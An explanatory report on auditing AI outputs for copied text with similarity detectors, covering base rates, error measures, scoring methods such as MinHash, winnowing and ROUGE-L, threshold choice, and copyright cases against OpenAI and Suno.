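# Base Rates and Error Costs When Auditing AI Outputs with Similarity Detectors

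## What a similarity audit does and the two ways it can be wrong

A similarity detector is a program that compares a piece of text or code with reference material and gives a numerical score for how closely they resemble each other. Universities have long used these programs to look for plagiarism in student essays. Similarity detectors are now also used on the outputs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn from enormous collections of human writing and occasionally reproduce a passage word for word or nearly so, which researchers call regurgitation. A similarity audit searches a set of AI outputs for regurgitation or for other resemblances that someone has reason to object to.

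An audit of this kind can flag an innocent output or miss a real case. How often each error happens depends on the detector and on the threshold the auditor sets. What the results mean also depends on how many of the audited outputs are real cases, which the detector does not affect.

### From outputs to flags

The auditor first collects outputs, either from logs of real use or by prompting the model. Software then compares each output with a reference index, a collection of texts, code or hashes chosen by the auditor, and gives each comparison a similarity score. (Hashes are short codes computed from files, so that identical files have identical codes.) The software flags every output that scores at or above a threshold the auditor sets. Finally, people review some or all of the flagged outputs. A flag that no one has reviewed is only a positive result from the detector.

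In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) ran a similarity audit on their own small Danish and English language model. They gave the model 64-token openings from its training data (a token is a word or a piece of one) and checked whether the next 64 tokens matched the original exactly. The training data served as the index, and the threshold, an exact match, was the strictest possible. Out of 136,612,444 trials, 5,562 produced a match. Another language model sorted these flags, and a person reviewed the result. Sixty-one contained coherent prose, and one more contained prose classed as expressive. The group counted these 62, about one flag in ninety, as potentially risky. The most serious was a predictable continuation of a repetitive traditional song.

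That result is reassuring for exact copying under that protocol. It has little bearing on looser copying, because the test would not have flagged a passage that the model reproduced with a word changed. The group also acknowledges that longer openings or adaptive prompts might extract more.

### Who runs them

Developers audit their own models. The Mimir group did this, and GitHub (2021) audited 453,780 suggestions from its coding assistant Copilot. Rights holders audit models from outside. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sampled ChatGPT's answers and found that the chatbot would reproduce GEMA members' lyrics on request, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered. GEMA then sued OpenAI over nine of those lyrics, as Meese (2025) describes in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

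For a company that adopts AI-written code, the audit runs all the time and mostly out of sight. Copilot compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of the public repositories on GitHub.com. The company decides whether its programmers may accept matches. If they may not, Copilot discards the matches. Otherwise, the programmer gets a link to the matching file and the name of its licence, where Copilot finds one. According to GitHub, typically fewer than one suggestion in a hundred matches. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so a clean result means only that Copilot found no match in that index. Companies accept the audit to reduce their risk. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a firm reusing licensed code without the licence information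 risks liability for infringement and harm to its reputation.

Courts make the comparison by hand. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court compared GEMA's nine lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German pop hit. The court concluded from the resemblance that the model had memorised the songs, though the judges did not know what specific data OpenAI had used in training. The judgment was not yet final when Meese wrote. In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno over outputs that closely imitated six well-known German songs, as The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reported.

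### Copied, disallowed, machine-written

All these auditors measure resemblance, but they are not all looking for the same thing. In medical research, the target condition is what a test is meant to find, as opposed to what it measures. At least three target conditions are called a "match", and an output can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

An output is copied if its text came from a particular source. But two programmers can write the same short function without seeing each other's work, and a model can likewise write a function that was not in its training data. Xu and colleagues tested this on WizardCoder, a code model with public training data. They asked it to complete 10,000 Python functions from its training set and 10,000 others that they had screened to make sure they were not in it. Its completions of the unseen functions generally resembled the originals less,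 but some still reached the maximum similarity score of 1. A high score alone therefore does not establish copying, at least for short and simple code.

To address this, they required more than resemblance. A case counts only if the original function is longer than ten lines, has a complexity above three (on a standard count of a program's branches), scores above 0.6 on text similarity and shares at least one identical comment with the output. 24 of the training functions met the rule, and none of the unseen functions did. On a fresh set of functions, with another model added, 33 outputs met the rule, all from the training set. Five developers and three lawyers then reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average each ruled out independent creation in 32. This is good evidence that the rule rarely flags independently created code. It doesn't show how many cases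 the rule misses, because nobody established how many of the other 9,976 completions of training functions the model had also recited.

The Munich court reasoned similarly about songs. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Whether an output is disallowed depends on a rule or a list, and may not depend on how the model produced it. A company that blocks every match with public code wants the matching suggestion removed whether the model memorised it or arrived at it independently. Copying is also often permitted. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier study for assuming that models should never produce licensed code, because open-source licences exist to allow reuse, provided the user meets their conditions. A company may be in the wrong if it reuses code without the attribution the licence asks for, but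 a similarity score does not show whether attribution was given.

Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text resembles an existing source. It doesn't arise in an audit of chatbot logs, since a machine wrote everything. It does arise for essays and web pages, where similarity detectors and AI-writing detectors can easily give opposite results. A student who pastes in an encyclopaedia article should score high on similarity and low on machine authorship, while a student who hands in a new chatbot essay should do the reverse. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reports both scores, and its guide *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* describes the AI percentage as "different from and independent of the similarity score."

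The similarity score is the percentage of a paper that matches something in the database. It is not a verdict or a probability of guilt, and Turnitin (2024) tells instructors to compare the paper with the suspected sources before they call anything plagiarism. An AI percentage is not a verdict or a probability of guilt either, and its meaning is less clear. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) writes that "98% AI-generated" might stand for a rescaled model score, a rank within some reference collection, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made. He also separates three claims that people tend to confuse, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: that a text looks machine-like, that a machine process produced it, and that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions.

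### The four outcomes

Once the auditor has chosen a target condition, every output falls into one of four groups. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 outputs, 100 of them copied, and the detector performs as follows.

| | Copied | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

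Filling in the columns requires knowing, by some means other than the detector, which outputs really are copied. Medicine calls this independent check the reference standard. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that researchers have increasingly dropped the older term "gold standard" because the supposedly definitive test can be faulty too. For AI outputs, the closest thing to a reference standard is a searchable copy of the training data, which the Mimir group had and GEMA did not.

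The standard measures all come from the table:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all outputs that are true cases: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. It also goes by the names true positive rate and recall.
- Specificity is the share of innocent outputs that the detector leaves alone: 9,801 out of 9,900, or 99%.
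- The false positive rate is the share of innocent outputs that it flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. It always equals one minus specificity.
- Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are true cases: 90 out of 189, or about 48%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged outputs that are innocent: 9,801 out of 9,811, or 99.9%.

Sensitivity uses only the copied column, while specificity and the false positive rate use only the innocent column. The predictive values are calculated along the rows, which mix copied and innocent outputs, so they depend on how many of each the audit contained. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test and predictive values as dependent on prevalence, but notes that the make-up of a population can also shift sensitivity and specificity.

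A text detector with 99% specificity on one kind of material may not have it on another, and this caveat deserves more weight than textbooks give it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors of machine-written text. One of them, the open version of Pangram, produced fewer false positives than the other on government and university sites but more on .com sites.

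People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value because the sentences describing them sound alike. In the table, the detector flags 90% of copied outputs, and 48% of flagged outputs are copies. Trevethan compares the mistake to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. He gives examples of real medical tests where the two figures differ widely, including a test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 15%. None of these measures alone determines the others, and he asks researchers to publish all four (sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values) along with the reference standard and the sample they used.

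Plain accuracy, the share of outputs that the detector gets right, is misleading here. The detector in the table classifies 98.9% of the outputs correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. The negative predictive value of 99.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because 99% of the outputs were innocent before the test.

### One output, or the whole system

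An auditor may want to know whether a particular output is a true case, or how often the system produces true cases. Counting the detector's flags can give the wrong frequency. In the table, the detector flags 189 outputs, or 1.89%, which is nearly twice the true rate. A different detector that missed 10 copies and wrongly flagged 10 innocent outputs would raise exactly 100 flags, which is the correct count. The errors would cancel in the total, but ten of the flagged outputs would still be innocent, and each error could still affect someone.

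Machine-learning researchers treat estimating frequencies as a separate task, called quantification. *LeQua@CLEF2022 (2021)*, which describes a research competition on quantification, gives the example of Twitter sentiment, where analysts rarely care about the mood of one tweet and want the proportions. It reports that "classify and count", which means labelling each item and adding up the labels, usually gives poor estimates. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy (2025)* attributes part of the difference between classification and quantification to an assumption about new data. Classifier designers assume it will resemble the training data, whereas someone estimating prevalence has to expect the mix to have changed, since the mix is what they are trying to measure.

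Some methods estimate the overall fraction of AI text in a collection without judging individual documents. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale (2024)* estimated how much of the peer review text at AI conferences chatbots had written or heavily revised. Its method has a language model write reviews from the same instructions that human reviewers receive, estimates how often each word appears in the human and machine reviews, and then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the actual conference reviews.

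Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on each page in a probability sample of 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. To correct for false positives, they used pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed, so nearly every flag was wrong. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Even with this narrow interval, the estimate would not justify a claim about any particular page.

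Judging a single output requires comparing the passage with its supposed source, measuring the length of the match, and estimating how likely a coincidence would be. GEMA had this evidence for nine songs, but its examples don't show how often ordinary users receive lyrics, because GEMA went looking for such outputs. Estimating a rate requires outputs drawn at random from a defined body of use, like the 20 million randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations discussed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A separate audit by Schneider-Kamp and colleagues shows how much the choice of prompts matters. When prompted with openings from one category of about 1.8 million training documents, the model reproduced verbatim runs of 50 tokens or more from 271 of them. With ordinary prompts, it reproduced such runs from one document in that category.

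## How similarity scores are computed and what they miss

Whether a copied output reaches the threshold depends first on how the software scores it. Some methods look for unbroken runs of matching text. Others count short sequences of shared words, compare the structure of programs, or estimate how close two texts are in meaning. A copy that scores near the maximum under one method can score near zero under another.

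Almost every method first normalises both texts by removing differences that should not count. The software may remove spaces, punctuation and capitalisation, and in code it may replace every variable name with the same letter. Removing punctuation lets the detector recognise a copy that someone has repunctuated, but it also discards details that might have shown the texts to be unrelated.

### Longest exact match

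The simplest score is the length of the longest run of characters or words that an output shares with a source. The auditor sets a minimum length, and any run at least that long counts as a match. GitHub's *Preview* described Copilot's filter in 2022 as blocking suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace.

Changing one name can defeat an exact-match threshold of 150 characters. If someone copies 200 characters and alters a name at the midpoint, only two matching runs of about 100 characters remain. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, consider exact matching inadequate for generated code because models often rename variables and functions to fit the user's project. According to GitHub, Copilot's code references also do not cover suggestions that the programmer has altered.

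Exact matching also picks up code that everyone writes the same way. GitHub gives the example of `const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`, a line that starts a web page built with the React library. It appears verbatim in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to do this. At about 65 characters, it is too short to trigger the filter alone, but the lines around it are often just as conventional.

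### Shared word sequences

In the 1990s, Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* proposed two scores that tolerate small edits. Both treat each text as a set of overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words, known as n-grams or shingles. The resemblance of two texts, also called their Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences found in both divided by the number found in either. The containment of one text in another is the share of the first text's sequences that also occur in the second.

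Take an invented source and an invented output:

- Source: The river rose overnight and flooded the lower town before anyone could leave.
- Output: The river rose overnight and flooded most of the lower town before dawn.

Each has thirteen words and therefore eleven three-word sequences.

| In both | Only in the source | Only in the output |
|---|---|---|
| the river rose | and flooded the | and flooded most |
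| river rose overnight | flooded the lower | flooded most of |
| rose overnight and | town before anyone | most of the |
| overnight and flooded | before anyone could | of the lower |
| the lower town | anyone could leave | town before dawn |
| lower town before | | |

Together, the two sentences contain sixteen different sequences and share six, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/16, or 0.375. The containment of the output in the source is 6/11, or 0.55. The longest shared run is six words, "the river rose overnight and flooded".

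The score depends heavily on sequence length. The same pair scores 9/15, or 0.60, with single words and 2/16, or 0.125, with five-word sequences. Broder explains that single words carry no information about order, so a scrambled text would score 100% against the original. He also explains that long sequences are fragile, because changing one word breaks every sequence that includes it. Replacing every third word leaves no three-word sequence intact.

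The score also depends on whether the detector measures resemblance (Jaccard similarity) or containment. Suppose a 100-word answer includes 40 consecutive words from a 1,000-word article and has nothing else in common with it. The two share 38 three-word sequences. The containment of the answer in the article is 38/98, or 39%, while the Jaccard similarity is 38/1,058, under 4%. An auditor who compared whole documents using a Jaccard threshold of 4% or higher would miss the passage.

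Comparing full sets against a large index takes too long, so Broder devised a shortcut now called MinHash. The software assigns every possible sequence a random rank and keeps only the lowest-ranked few from each document, a summary called a sketch. When two documents are combined, every sequence is equally likely to rank lowest, so the probability that both documents contain the lowest-ranked one equals their Jaccard similarity. Checking the 200 lowest-ranked sequences estimates that similarity with a typical error of about 0.03 if the true value is 0.375. Broder thought 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. A sketch of this fixed size cannot estimate containment, so it is a poor tool for finding a copied paragraph inside a book.

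### Fingerprints

Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, published a method in 2003 that does find copied passages inside longer documents. They illustrate it with a pop lyric, "A do run run run, a do run run":

1. Remove the spaces, punctuation and capitals, which leaves 21 letters.
2. List the overlapping five-letter sequences, of which there are 17, and compute a hash of each.
3. Slide a window along the list, four hashes at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window.

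Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, so only five of the 17 survive. Those five are the document's fingerprints. Any run of eight letters that two documents share fills a whole window in both, and identical windows yield the same smallest hash, so at least one fingerprint must agree. Runs of fewer than five letters produce no match. (A change of one letter gives an ordinary hash an entirely different value, whereas the perceptual hashes that services use to recognise known images change only slightly when the image does.)

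On 500,000 web pages, with 50-character sequences and windows of 100, the method kept about 2% of the hashes and was guaranteed to detect any shared run of at least 149 characters. An older technique, which keeps every hash divisible by 50, stored about as many but left one stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no fingerprint, so a copy made from that stretch would have gone unnoticed.

Winnowing runs inside MOSS, a service that teachers use to check programming assignments. Schleimer and colleagues report that each type of document has a sequence length at which matches are likely to result from copying, and that a slightly shorter length brings in many obvious false positives. They say this comes from looking over results, not from formal experiments. They also write that nobody has ever reported a false positive, but there they mean a hash collision, where two different strings have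 the same hash, so the claim doesn't cover students who independently wrote the same code.

### Edit distance and ROUGE-L

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Turning the flood source into the output takes five word edits: inserting "most" and "of", replacing "anyone" with "dawn", and deleting "could" and "leave".

Researchers first used ROUGE-L to grade automatic summaries. It is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the flood sentences, that list has ten words, "the river rose overnight and flooded" followed by "the lower town before." Dividing ten by thirteen gives a score of 0.77, about twice the Jaccard value for the same pair.

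*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) used ROUGE-L to measure copying from novels. It gave models 200 words of a book, compared the continuation with the next 50 words, and counted a score above 0.8 as literal copying. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored above 0.8 in 0.2% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 10.5%. The flood output would score just below 0.8.

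Both scores tolerate scattered word changes better than exact matching does, but they handle rearrangement badly. Swapping the two halves of a text can halve its longest common subsequence with the original while leaving nearly all its three-word sequences intact. Unrelated English texts also score above zero, because they share small words such as "the" and "of" in the same order. Each score requires comparing whole texts in pairs, so these methods work best when the auditor already has a suspected source.

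### Structure of code

Gurioli and colleagues list the four kinds of copied code, or clones, that software researchers distinguish. Exact clones differ only in whitespace, comments and layout. Renamed clones have new names or values. Near-miss clones have statements added, removed or changed, and semantic clones do the same job with different code.

A detector can catch renamed clones by splitting a program into tokens (keywords, names, operators), replacing every name with a placeholder, and comparing what remains. A syntax-tree detector parses the program into a tree that records which statements sit inside which loops and conditions, then looks for matching branches. An inserted statement leaves most branches unchanged, so this method can also find some near-miss clones. Neither method is very good at finding semantic clones.

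Ignoring names produces more innocent matches. Without them, `total = 0; for x in items: total += x` and `cost = 0; for p in prices: cost += p` are identical, and thousands of programmers have written that loop independently. Schleimer and colleagues found that a small increase in sequence length made up for replacing all names with one constant. But discarding names and comments also removes evidence of copying. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, calls ignoring them a common problem with plagiarism tools. An identical comment is hard to explain except by copying, so the rule Xu and colleagues used on WizardCoder requires one.

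### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give related texts similar lists. The similarity score for two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Because the numbers need not depend on exact wording, a paraphrase, or code with renamed identifiers, can still score high against the original.

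Gurioli and colleagues trained a network that turns each piece of code into 1,024 numbers. Their system uses these to find the 100 closest pieces in an index, then ranks those by the Jaccard similarity of their winnowing fingerprints. On 100,000 pieces of code with some names altered, it found the true source about as well as winnowing alone on 30-token fragments and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. It is also much faster than winnowing alone on a large index. The alterations were mild, though. The test replaced a word only if it was longer than three characters and occurred more than twice in the fragment, and then only one time in five, so many original names remained for winnowing to match.

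An embedding search returns the nearest items even when the index doesn't contain the source, so a result is only a possible source. Two reporters covering the same flood will produce articles with similar embeddings because they describe the same events. But a single copied sentence may barely change the embedding of a long, otherwise original article.

Most of these methods miss copying of style and plot. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, argue that word overlap, edit distance and embeddings are all poorly suited to judging them. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of copying by giving models a story opening based on an event in a novel, asking for an original story, and counting how many of the novel's other characters appeared. The share of stories above their threshold was 4.5% for the small Llama 3 model and 15.6% for the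 large one. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell while this non-literal kind rose, so an audit based on word matching would have shown an improvement. However, the openings were based on the novels, so the prompts themselves led to some of the overlap.

Scharrenberg and Sun instead have a language model grade how similar two texts are in voice, character, plot and other features. Their test models already showed some stylistic resemblance to a set of historical Dutch books before the researchers trained them on those books. Some of that resemblance probably involves no copying, and the researchers say legal experts still need to validate the scores.

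### Resemblance without copying

Even a perfect score does not show why two texts match. Both may contain boilerplate, such as a licence notice. MOSS handles this by fingerprinting the material that an instructor hands out and discarding any match to it, and Gurioli and colleagues ignore hashes that occur in more than 0.5% of their documents. Two articles that quote the same speech share a long run of text even if neither copied the other. Texts that report the same fact can also match, because there are few ways to state it. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in its copyright dispute with The New York Times and other news publishers, gives the example that the Dow reached 54,744 on August 5, 2026. Most sentences reporting this will look alike.

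Copyright law treats copying and resemblance as separate questions, and the distinction is useful for defining a target condition. In the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts often infer it from resemblance together with access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see the work. If the resemblance is too close for independent creation to be believable, courts call it striking similarity, and some courts will infer copying from it without separate proof of access. For text that a language model learned in training, access means that the work was in the training data.

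Substantial similarity concerns how much of the author's protected expression the defendant took, and facts and ideas are not protected. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the publishers' case in New York, ruled in 2025 that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. Book authors made a similar complaint in another case before him, and OpenAI compared the book summaries to the news summaries, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In October 2025 Stein let the authors' claim proceed, relying on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). He decided only that the complaint was adequate, not that OpenAI had infringed. A summary of a novel may share as little wording with its source as a summary of a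 news report does, so a count of shared sequences would not separate the two cases.

An auditor looking for plagiarism needs another definition. Chen and colleagues point out that copying long passages with proper credit might be copyright infringement but not plagiarism, and that paraphrasing someone's facts might be plagiarism without infringing copyright.

### Chance matches and the size of the index

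Every comparison with an item in the index is another chance to be wrong. Let *a* be the probability that one comparison produces a false match, and *M* the number of comparisons. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *a*. If the comparisons are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *a*)^*M*, so the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*M*.

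If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match and the index holds 100 million items, the detector will wrongly flag about 9.5% of innocent outputs. An audit of 10,000 innocent outputs would produce about 950 false flags. With a billion items in the index, the rate rises to 63%. The same detector tested on an index of 10,000 items would have a rate of only 0.001%, so a false positive rate measured on a small index is little help in estimating the rate on a large one. To hold the rate at 1% with 100 million items, the auditor needs a threshold strict enough to reduce the chance of a false match to about one in ten billion per comparison.

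Hash collisions follow this arithmetic fairly closely. Schleimer and colleagues computed nearly two billion hashes from their web pages. With 32-bit hashes, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, a new and unrelated string would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of colliding with one of them. They used 64-bit hashes, which cut the chance to about one in ten billion.

Independence fails for real text because people repeat some strings constantly and most strings hardly ever. In 20,000 of the web pages, 82% of the fingerprints occurred once, while one sequence occurred 3,270 times. The most common strings came from menus, legal disclaimers and repetitive filler. Indexes also contain many copies of the same document, and comparing an output with a hundred copies of one page amounts to a single comparison. When Broder and colleagues grouped 30 million web pages by resemblance, 5.3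 million belonged to groups of identical pages.

This changes which outputs get flagged, and how many. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a stock phrase found in 1,000 of the 100 million items, and the other outputs match nothing. The average false match rate per comparison is still one in a billion, but the detector flags 0.01% of outputs instead of the 9.5% given by the formula. The formula's result is close to a worst case, since the probability of at least one false match can never exceed *M* times *a*, which is 10%. Each flagged output would have 1,000 matching items, which a reviewer could easily mistake for overwhelming evidence of copying when they mainly show that the phrase is common.

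### A rule with two conditions

In their lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times and the Daily News plaintiffs, a group of regional newspapers, proposed a rule in September 2026 for choosing which articles to present as clearly copied into training data, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The comparison first removes quoted material and everything except letters. An article then qualifies if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Articles that fall short would go to a jury. The judge had not ruled on the motions by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

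An article must meet both conditions of the rule. The 80% condition sets a minimum containment score, which allows for some editing. An 800-word article has 798 three-word sequences, and changing one word breaks at most three of them, so a copy could differ in about 50 scattered words and still qualify. The 16-word condition helps exclude articles made largely of common phrases, because unrelated texts rarely share a run that long. Removing quotations keeps articles from meeting this condition just because they quote the same speech.

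Stripping out everything except letters may introduce errors. According to PPC Land, the publishers' works include a set of sports results from July 1941. Without the digits, results for the same teams on two different days could look nearly identical.

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, instead proposed counting an article as an exact match at 95% containment, and as a revised version at 80% containment if the Jaccard similarity of the two texts' single words is also above 50%. The Jaccard condition helps prevent false matches between texts of very different lengths. A long enough document will contain most of the words in a short article by chance, but it will also contain many others, which lowers the Jaccard score.

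These rules would not help much in finding copies in ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, the longest verbatim passages that experts in the case identified were 29 and 43 words. A 43-word run meets the 16-word condition, but it accounts for only 41 of the 798 three-word sequences in an 800-word article, about 5%.

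## Choosing and testing a threshold

The publishers' rule in the New York Times case sets thresholds at 80% of an article's three-word sequences and at a run of 16 words, and different thresholds would select different articles. Lowering a threshold catches more copies but also flags more outputs that aren't copies. An auditor who has some outputs known for certain to be copies or not can measure this trade-off before choosing a threshold.

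### The ROC curve

Innocent outputs do not all get the same score, and neither do copies, and the two ranges usually overlap. Suppose the scores of innocent outputs form a bell curve centred on 0 and the scores of copies form one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use this pair to test methods of setting thresholds. The share of each bell curve that lies above the threshold gives the two rates:

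| Threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the top right corner, where the detector flags everything, to the bottom left, where it flags nothing. If the scores are unrelated to copying, the detector flags copies and innocent outputs at the same rate, so the curve is a straight diagonal. The better the detector, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

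With these bell curves, in the audit of 10,000 outputs with 100 copies among them, a threshold of 1 catches 84 copies and flags about 1,570 innocent outputs. A threshold of 3 catches 16 copies and flags about 13 innocent outputs. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

A common shortcut is to pick the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Here that threshold is 1. Youden's J weights the two rates equally, so it does not account for there being 99 innocent outputs for every copy.

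### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent output. This is because, when the threshold is the score of one innocent output, the sensitivity is the probability that a copy outscores that output, and the area is the average of these sensitivities over all innocent outputs. An area of 1 means that every copy outscores every innocent output, and guessing gives 0.5. For the two bell curves, the area is about 0.92.

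An area below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score innocent outputs higher than true cases. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), *Rank*, a simple method of detecting machine-written text, had an area of 0.949 on clean text. Its average area was 0.068 after random replacements in the text at rates from 5% to 50%.

The area under the ROC curve gives every false positive rate equal weight, including rates too high for any auditor to accept. Half of the range it covers consists of false positive rates above 50%, where the detector flags more than half of all innocent outputs. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) object to this way of rating detectors of machine-written text in *Beyond Easy Wins*.

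The damage shows in a pair of simulated detectors from Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Both give scores between 0 and 1. With detector A, the copies' scores spread evenly over the whole range and the innocent scores bunch near 0. With detector B, the innocent scores spread evenly and the copies' scores bunch near 1. Both have an area of 0.8, but the score distributions imply very different sensitivities at the same false positive rate:

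| False positive rate | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 47.3% | 18.5% |
| 16% | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 93.8% |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 28%. Detector B's advantage above that rate offsets its disadvantage below it, so the areas under the two curves are equal. In the audit of 10,000 outputs, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about ten false flags. At that rate, detector A would find 18 of the 100 copies, and detector B would probably find none.

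Adham, Duwe and Hoos (2026), in *Codetector*, therefore call one detector superior to another only if its curve lies above the other's throughout. They compared five methods of detecting AI-written code and found that this was more likely when the gap between two detectors in area under the curve was larger. When the curves cross, the choice depends on the detector's use. They note that someone keeping AI-written code out of a training set needs high sensitivity and can tolerate false flags, while someone checking student submissions needs a low false positive rate.

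### Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate

Another option is to report sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate instead of the area under the ROC curve. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, uses sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate as its main measure, partly because falsely accusing someone of using AI can do real harm. The area is a secondary measure because a detector can have a respectable area but almost no sensitivity at that rate.

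Sensitivity also depends heavily on the test material. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), the detector Fast-DetectGPT had a sensitivity of about 95% at a 1% false positive rate on stories written by a small Llama 3 model. On news text from GPT-5, its sensitivity at the same false positive rate was 2%. When the permitted false positive rate rose to 5%, it caught 4% of the GPT-5 text, less than the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

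A partial area under the ROC curve depends less on a single point. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* takes the area between false positive rates of 0% and 5% and divides it by 0.05, which gives the average sensitivity over that range. For Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair, this average is 38% for detector A and under 10% for detector B. Ayoobi and colleagues keep the whole curve but give less weight to high false positive rates, halving the weight for every increase of five percentage points.

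Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high for an audit of rare events. If one output in 10,000 is a copy, that rate produces about a hundred false flags for each copy. The auditor needs to know the detector's sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.01% or lower, and few published tests include enough uncopied texts to measure it.

The ROC curve also does not show the thresholds. Suppose that every output on legal documents, copied or innocent, scores one point higher than in the bell-curve example. The ROC curve would be the same, but an auditor who had chosen a threshold of 3, expecting a false positive rate of 0.13%, would get 2.3%. Short texts often cause this kind of failure. Ayoobi and colleagues try to measure this failure by finding the threshold with the best Youden's J separately for each writing style, model or attack, and lowering a detector's rating if the false positive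 rate at those thresholds varies a lot.

### Precision-recall curves and the dispute over them

The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold moves. Unlike the ROC curve, it changes with the base rate. The precision of a detector that guesses at random equals the base rate at every threshold, so its curve lies near the bottom of the plot when cases are rare.

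Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that the precision-recall plot is better than the ROC plot for rare cases. They ran their simulated detectors on 1,000 true cases mixed with 1,000 innocent ones, then on 1,000 mixed with 10,000. The ROC curves were the same both times. At the threshold where detector B found 500 true cases, it raised 160 false flags in the even mix, for a precision of about 76%. In the uneven mix it raised 1,600, and precision fell to about 24%. The ROC plot shows both results as the same point, at a false positive rate of 16%, so the reader has to work out the drop in precision. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) also rejects the ROC area for its own purposes, because a small false positive rate can still mean many false positives when most items are innocent.

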